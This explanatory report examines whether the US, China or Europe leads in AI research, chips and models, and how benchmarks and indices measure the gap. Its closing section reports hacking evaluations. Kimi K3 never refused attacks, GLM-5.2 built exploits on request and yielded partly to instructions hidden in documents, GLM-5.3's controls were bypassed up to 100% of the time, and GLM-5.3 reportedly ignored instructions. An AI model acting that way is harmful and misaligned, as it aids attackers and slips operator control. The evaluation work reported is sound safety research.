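# Competition between the US, China and Europe over AI and related technologies, and whether it should shape democratic AI policy

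## The competition and the argument built on it

The United States, China and European countries compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and make the computer chips it runs on. They also compete in quantum technology and biotechnology, which governments often name alongside AI. Companies do most of the work, but governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power, funding research and factories and restricting what firms may sell abroad. Many people in democracies believe that China leads in AI or soon will. Some conclude that democracies must invest faster, regulate less or accept thinner safety margins, meaning less time, less testing and fewer protective measures between what a system could do and what its makers allow. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of how AI systems are made, because the three regions hold very different positions in that process.

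### From chip design to chatbot

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To set these numbers, a developer starts with random values, feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, and runs a program that adjusts the values a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Further rounds reward the model for solving problems and giving useful answers. This whole process, called training, takes so much arithmetic that developers need specialized chips.

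A few companies design those chips. The American company Nvidia is by far the largest. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD, which are also American, design their own chips, as does China's Huawei, whose Ascend series accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* adds two smaller Chinese designers, Cambricon and Biren, and one partly European company, Arm, which it lists as British and Japanese. The leading suppliers of chip design software, Cadence and Synopsys, are American.

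Most companies that design these chips don't own the factories that make them. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, which gives Europe its strongest position in the supply chain. TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML are all chokepoints, meaning suppliers that others need and cannot soon replace, and none of them is Chinese. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US rules restricted its access to TSMC.

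Buyers then install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centers. At full load, each chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. By late 2025, the world's AI data centers had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts. Leading AI companies that publish a breakdown of their spending put between 54% and 62% of it into chips and computing time, according to Epoch AI.

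Developers train their models in these data centers, then use the same kinds of chip to answer users. People use the models through an app, through other companies' software or, for some models, by downloading them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are prominent in China. Europe has fewer prominent developers, and the best known is Mistral, in Paris. The European industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wrote that the EU "underperforms in Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Semiconductors", though it ranked Europe among the leaders in connectivity and wind energy.

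### Some terms

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. For example, 10,000 chips that each do half an H100's work count as 5,000 H100 equivalents.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one in July 2026, when DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) compared a new Chinese rival with it.

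An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude's weights private and sells access to the model. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", although a developer can publish the weights without publishing the training data.

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used the outputs of its own R1 model to train six smaller models. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of sending their models large numbers of queries to extract advanced reasoning. Beijing rejects the accusations as baseless, according to DW.

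*Export controls* are government limits on selling specific goods to specific countries or firms. Under US controls, a company must get a license from the Commerce Department before shipping certain advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Governments group AI with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology because they expect all four to transform many industries, have both military and civilian uses, and carry a risk of being used to violate human rights. The European Commission's *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023) gives these criteria. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) similarly lists AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as "potentially transformative" and counts semiconductors among the technologies on which American military superiority depends.

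### The contest from 2017 to 2026

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council ranks China second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, but concedes that the country lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things.

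The United States acted on the chips. On October 7, 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave military uses and human-rights abuses as the reasons, and one official quoted there pointed to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had stated a broader aim three weeks earlier. The United States, Sullivan said, should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, a phrase that BIS took up in its own briefing, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards. Some experts then put the United States three years or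 more ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

That confidence suffered in January 2025. On January 20 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", one of the leading American reasoning models of the time, and published the weights under a license that lets anyone use, sell and distill the model. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On January 27 investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia's fell by nearly 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* and StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* differ slightly on how much value Nvidia lost, but both describe the loss as the largest in one day for any company.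 Shares also fell elsewhere in the chain, by over 19% at the chip company Broadcom, more than 15% at TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML (Fortune, 2025).

Investors feared that if a Chinese company could match a leading American model cheaply, developers might need far fewer expensive chips, and American firms might have less of a lead than their share prices implied. The panic was wrong about chip demand. In December 2025 a Micron executive described the worst mismatch between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry, and Epoch AI's figures show the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubling about every nine months since 2024. The crash is also weak evidence about the American lead, because share prices reflect investors' expectations and DeepSeek had reported its own test results. R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory could publish a strong reasoning model while the chip controls were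 in force.

The US has since both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue, the opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been using American chips remotely, a loophole McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Since November 19 the government has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

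Chinese developers had meanwhile narrowed the American lead. In July 2026 Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open model that rivaled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Two news organizations, publishing within about a day of each other, differed on how much of the lead remained. Chow wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, while DW put it at a few months. (The *Post* belongs to Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the story.) DW gave China the edge in pricing and deployment and said Washington was intent on keeping the lead at the frontier. The two governments are also talking. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), from September, describes them as competing over models, chips and supply chains while exploring ways to manage the technology's risks.

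### The racing argument and its three conclusions

The simplest form of the racing argument is that whoever leads in AI will gain great economic and military power, that China is close to leading or already does, and that democracies must therefore speed up AI development or loosen its rules. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the best-known official version. It takes the space race as its model and from the start describes AI development as a "race to achieve global dominance". It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A few months later, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) named the worldwide spread of American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", as one of the country's core interests.

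China's State Council reasoned the same way in 2017. It observed that the major developed countries were trying to seize the initiative in AI and concluded that China had to seize it too. European officials worry more about dependence. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said in 2023 that the EU "wants to be a player, and not a playground".

People draw three different conclusions from the argument, often in one speech.

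One proposal is to invest faster in research, data centers and the power to run them. Two of the three pillars on the website of the White House's *AI Action Plan* are "Accelerating Innovation" and "Building AI Infrastructure". DIGITALEUROPE also wants more investment for Europe in critical technologies, not only in AI.

Another conclusion is that governments should regulate less. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Global Government Forum, *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*). The White House strategy of August 2026 calls for changing or eliminating excessive regulation that inhibits industry's contribution to national security. It adds that preparing for unforeseen breakthroughs "cannot mean halting technological progress". This conclusion affects safety most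 directly, because a rule that requires testing before release delays developers.

The remaining conclusion is that a country should hold its rival back, which was Sullivan's aim in 2022 and is the aim of the chip controls. This doesn't require anyone at home to hurry, and a government could even spend the months it gains on safety work.

Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. A country can pay for data centers and still insist on safety tests, and a supporter of chip controls can oppose deregulation. The aims sometimes conflict, as when the H200 sales brought revenue to Nvidia and the US government but gave Chinese firms some of the compute that the 2022 rules were meant to deny them. The US government also does not want to compete everywhere. Its August 2026 strategy accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve the country in some areas, as with the bans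 on biological and chemical weapons.

All three share a claim about who is ahead, which can mean several things. A country has a research lead if it produces more of a field's influential scientific papers than any other country. It has a capability lead if its systems do more than a rival's, and a production lead if it can make the technology at a scale, quality and cost that rivals cannot match. A country can have one of these leads without the others. In 2017, by its own account, China was near the top in papers and patents but lacked high-end chips. Developers also don't all pursue the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints they work under and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Judging whether democracies should speed up requires evidence of who leads, in what sense,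 and in which of the four technologies.

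## Leading in research: what counts of papers and patents show

The most quoted evidence for Chinese leadership is a count of scientific papers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, has run its Critical Technology Tracker since March 2023, with money from the Australian government and, at the start, from the US State Department. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) ranked China first in 37 of 44 technologies. The tracker now covers 74, and China leads in 69 of them. ASPI's count covers only research, so quoting that figure without the word "research" makes it sound like a measure of who has the better technology.

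### How ASPI counts

For each technology, ASPI's staff write a search query and run it on Web of Science, a large database of journal and conference papers. They use a rolling five-year window, currently 2021 to 2025, and keep only the most-cited 10% of papers from each year. They compare papers within the same year because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

Each remaining paper gets one unit of credit, split equally among its authors. In the example in ASPI's *Methodology*, each of a paper's five authors gets 20%, and an author who lists two institutions passes 10% to each. ASPI adds up the credit by country, and the country with the largest total has the research lead. As a check, ASPI computes each country's H-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of the country's papers have at least *h* citations each. Where the two measures put different countries first, ASPI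 considers the contest too close to call.

A second rating, "technology monopoly risk", describes how concentrated the research is. A field is high risk if the leading country produces at least three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Medium risk requires twice the output and five of the ten. A field must meet both conditions, so it is low risk if the leader has 3.5 times the next country's output but only four of the top institutions. Advanced aircraft engines are an extreme case. In 2019–2023 China produced 63.1% of the high-impact papers, nine times the next country's share, and had all ten of the top institutions, according to Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*.

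The rating measures where expertise is concentrated, which ASPI treats as an early sign of possible dominance in military technology or manufacturing. "Monopoly" is a strong word for concentrated expertise, because anyone can read a published paper, whereas a chipmaker that needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine can buy it only from ASML.

### From three fields to 69

In 2003–2007 the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies in ASPI's tracker, and China in three. By 2013–2017 China was ahead of the United States in 28, and by 2019–2023 it led in 57. ASPI added ten technologies in 2025, which brought China's total to 66 of 74.

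The March 2026 update, published as *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, raised that to 69. The number of fields at high risk of a Chinese monopoly rose from 33 to 41 and now includes machine learning. China overtook the United States in three fields where the American lead had been narrow: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. Together with the earlier updates, this leaves the United States first in quantum computing, vaccines, atomic clocks, neuroprosthetics and geoengineering.

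If the European Union is counted as one country, it leads in three fields, down from four after losing first place in small satellites. Germany is in the top five in 27 fields, Italy in 16 and France in two. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands is the top institution in quantum computing research.

These figures are good evidence of research effort, which is what ASPI says it measures. They may also be a sign of later strength. Wong Leung and colleagues point to electric batteries, where China turned its research lead into manufacturing, but they also found fields where China has been slow to do so. A lead in papers can also be a sign of weakness. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reports their view that China sometimes publishes most on technologies where it is behind and trying to catch up.

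AI chips may be such a case. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* puts China first in research on AI hardware, with a high monopoly risk, yet Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. China may be about to overtake, or it may be publishing heavily because it can't buy the best chips, and a count of papers can't show which. It also leaves out factories, finished products and any research that companies or defense laboratories keep secret.

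ASPI's conclusion that democracies should spend more on research and pool their efforts fits the evidence. The tracker provides much less support for loosening AI safety rules, because requiring tests before release does little to stop scientists from publishing.

### Citation habits and field boundaries

Zhang (2023), an innovation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, objected soon after the launch that ASPI had equated research output with the ability to innovate. By Zhang's figures, less than 4% of Chinese universities' research output had become industrial capability. Zhang also argued that ASPI gave too little weight to the influence of journals and authors, and that counting self-citations favors large organizations. ASPI considers self-citations legitimate. Scientists build on their own earlier work and that of nearby colleagues, so the issue is whether Chinese papers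 get more citations from within China than the size of Chinese science would explain.

In *Paper tiger*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) traced 202 million citations to articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and found that Chinese articles were disproportionately cited from within China. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States. Large countries naturally cite themselves often, so the economists subtracted each country's share of the world's papers, which left a home bias of 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias of any country in 18 of 20 scientific fields. Correcting for home bias moved China from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

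That is a serious problem for any ranking by citations. ASPI's check with the H-index doesn't solve it, because the H-index also counts citations. Correcting for it could plausibly reverse a narrow lead, such as China's in natural language processing, but probably not a ninefold one. The study also pools two decades, which understates China's current strength. Over that period, China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, and its share in computer science rose from 2.4% to 42.5%.

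The tally also depends on how ASPI divides research into fields. Its staff choose the search terms, and "69 of 74" gives geoengineering the same weight as machine learning. Splitting a broad field that China leads into several narrow ones would raise China's score. China led in eight of the ten fields that ASPI added in 2025, including computer vision and generative AI. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), ASPI chose these fields through consultation and a review of the technology strategies of Australia and its allies, and refreshed the whole dataset to keep results comparable. The choice therefore wasn't arbitrary, but the equal weighting is still open to objection. Field boundaries can't explain the long-term trend, because ASPI used the same 64 fields when it compared 2003–2007 with 2019–2023.

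### Natural language processing

Natural language processing, the study of programs that work with human language, is the research field closest to chatbots. The United States still led it in 2019–2023, although China had caught up in papers per year. China now leads in this research, but American companies still have the strongest language models.

One reason is that the companies building these models publish less of what they know. If a company finds a better way to train models and keeps it secret, its models improve but its country's count of papers and patents does not rise. Companies made over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or number of parameters for several of their largest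 models. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024.

ASPI's cutoff also counts all high-impact papers equally. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their paper would count the same as one that barely reached the top 10%, and it is now too old for the five-year window. Good papers also can't replace advanced chips, which export controls make harder to get in China.

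### AI papers and patents

Stanford HAI's own counts cover AI as a whole and use a different database. They show how much the ranking depends on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | not given |
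| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 4.2% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

The United States does better when only the most cited papers are counted. It produces fewer than half as many AI papers as China but has more of the 100 most cited. So ASPI can rate machine learning as close to a Chinese monopoly while Stanford HAI finds the two countries nearly level among the most cited papers. The American lead in the top 100 has shrunk since 2021, when the United States had 64 of the papers and China 33. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, so a combined Chinese figure could exceed the American one, depending on how many papers have authors in both Hong Kong and mainland China. Each country's share of all AI papers is less certain, because the database had no country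 for 39% of them.

Europe's AI papers receive nearly as many citations as China's and many more than those of the United States, but Europe has few AI patents and very few notable models. So its weakness in AI is not mainly a shortage of research.

The gap between quantity and influence is widest in patents. China received almost three-quarters of the AI patents granted in 2024, but later patents cite American ones far more. About 44% of Chinese AI patents are never cited, compared with 19% of American ones. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter and a weaker source, adds that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their applications abroad. A patent protects an invention only where it is granted, so most of these inventions have no protection in foreign markets. The citation figures are biased, however, because they go back to 2010 and the American share of new AI patents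 was much higher a decade ago. Inventors in every country also tend to cite patents from their own country.

### An index that ranks the United States first

Some researchers combine many measures into one score. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, June 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. It puts the United States ahead of China and Europe in all five, although ASPI's data are among its inputs.

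Much of the difference comes from the weights. For each measure, the team gave the best country a score of 1 and the worst 0, then multiplied the scores by a weight and added up the results. In AI, China leads in publications, which count for only 20% of the total, and in data (15%), which the team measured by internet users and broadband connections. The United States leads in private funding (20%), notable models (15%), supercomputers (15%) and the accuracy of its top language models (10%). That gives it the lead on measures worth 60% of the total, against 35% for China. The remaining 5% covers regulation and international engagement.

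The team also weighted the five technologies, from 35% for semiconductors and 25% for AI down to 5% for quantum technology. These weights affect the size of the American lead but can't reverse it, because the US is ahead in all five. They matter more for Europe, whose low score in semiconductors reduces its total to about half the American total.

Rosenbach and colleagues call their weights provisional and let users change them on a website. If AI were scored only on publications and data, China would rank first. The measures are also rough. Private funding measures spending rather than results, and the supercomputer count leaves out much of the computing power that companies use for AI. Most of the data come from 2023, before DeepSeek released R1. Rosenbach's team wrote that R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models had shown the American lead in AI "may be more vulnerable than previously assumed".

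## Leading in AI models: how far behind China is

How vulnerable the American lead is depends partly on its size, and published estimates differ widely. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around 3%, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Both could be right, because the figures come from different tests and measure different things. A percentage compares scores on the same day, while a lag in months compares the dates on which the two countries reached the same score.

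A lag in months can also mean two things. Most analysts look backward and ask how long ago the best American model was at the level of today's best Chinese model. The alternative is to forecast how long China will need to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both in July. Scaling01 put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about five months behind by the backward measure, and forecast that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview roughly nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it in April.

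### From test scores to months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI adapts a method from school examinations called item response theory. The students are AI models, and the exam questions are tasks from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, CAISI (2026) gives this formula:

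p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is 1 above the difficulty, and 27% of the time if its ability is 1 below.

Ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) can't be observed directly, so CAISI used a statistical program to find the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, and plotted each model's score against its release date. The lag is how much earlier an American model reached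 the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, so CAISI put China about eight months behind.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. If 200 points triple the odds, this 460-point gap multiplies them by 3^(460/200), or about 12. In July CAISI described the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, which gives about 14.

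Suppose the true figure is 13. DeepSeek V4 Pro would then succeed about 88% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but only 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The same difference in ability therefore looks small on easy tests and large on hard ones. On one set of high school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on difficult hacking challenges the scores were 32% and 71%.

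### Why a gap of 2.7% means little

The best-known percentage for the gap is 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, as of March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 1,503 on Arena, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

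Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Its scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its pairings. With a 39-point lead, Claude should therefore beat ByteDance's model in about 56% of their pairings.

The 2.7% gap is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%, but people would still prefer Claude 56% of the time. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences on ordinary benchmarks, in another unit. The 56% does show that people who ask everyday questions find the two models close, though many of those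 questions don't require a frontier model's full ability.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, uses a benchmark called LiveBench, whose scores have a real zero. It put the US lead over China at an average of 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, then 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On October 5 it reported the 3% gap that China Daily repeated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on the list.

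That trend is informative because Bloomberg Intelligence used the same benchmark throughout, but the size of the gap is less informative. If the scores are roughly shares of tasks solved, Anthropic's model had only about 1.2 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, compared with 12 to 14 times in CAISI's comparison. DeepSeek had released a better model in the meantime, but the benchmark also has few tasks hard enough to separate the leading models, which score above 80 on it. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea cautioned that such rankings change.

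### Benchmarks that developers choose

DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro gives a much smaller lag than CAISI's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% for V4 Pro, 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles, they were 46%, 63% and 79%, in the same order.

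A developer can do better on familiar benchmarks by publishing only the flattering results, training on tasks that resemble the test, or letting test questions slip into the training data. CAISI's comparison doesn't show which of these happened at DeepSeek, and American companies have the same incentives. But Epoch AI (2026) cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones.

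Other Chinese launches fit the pattern. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 observed, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or very long documents. The Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

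Private tests don't always favor the American model. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a May 2026 post by security researchers, describes a private test of ten hacking scenarios in which Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6.

CAISI's figures should also be treated with caution because it belongs to the department that runs the chip export controls, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench. In its favor, CAISI published its formula and scores, ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check for errors. The best test of its figures is whether independent groups get similar ones.

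### Estimates in months since 2023

Epoch AI also estimates a single ability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many benchmarks. To find the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the gap averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

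For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones instead. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) measured only hacking ability, as did Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

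| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall | 4.4 to 5.3 |
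| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| By November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 |

Small changes in method shift these estimates by months. Epoch AI gets its figure of four months by counting an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher adds two months. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between May and July, but its July tests left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly, which may explain part of the fall.

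The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of index. When scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis, the lag was only about 1.5 months. That index gives 58% of its weight to work as an agent and short coding tasks, at which Kimi K3 is strong. The choice of index may be why one newspaper reported the model's lag as weeks and another as a few months.

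Even so, most estimates put China four to eight months behind in general ability, and an American research institute, a British government body and a US agency arrived at similar ranges. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months. None of them puts China ahead overall, so the evidence supports the premise that China is close behind in general models and contradicts the premise that it already leads. Chinese models do lead at some tasks. In July Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building web pages, and ByteDance's Seedance is among the strongest video generators.

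It is less certain whether the gap is closing. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind in hacking, and that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of the latter range, which suggests that the gap may have stopped narrowing, at least in hacking.

### Hacking ability and safeguards

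Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability most closely, because it can help criminals as well as the people who defend networks. On July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US government's CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

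The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models built attacks that could run any code for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 built none. These results are preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders watching it. Still, the last steps of an attack do most of the damage, and Kimi K3 was weakest at those steps.

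The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For an attacker who relies on public models, the gap would therefore be smaller than in the test scores, because the stronger American models might refuse to help.

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were more mixed. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It resisted hijacking by instructions hidden in emails or documents better than other open-weight models, but not as well as closed American ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

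In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic researchers then tested the controls and bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

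Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a test by the security firm Irregular is a useful check. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

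In a joint report with the House's China committee on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. Its main example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a five-month lag, which is hardly different from six. The committee has a stronger point about access, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, while Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3.

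### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates are based on models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it was announced, according to scaling01, who suspects that American companies have held back stronger models since. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason. Chinese developers also wait, but the known delays are shorter, at two weeks for GLM-5.3's weights and 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights. The American lead is therefore probably longer inside the laboratories than among released models, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

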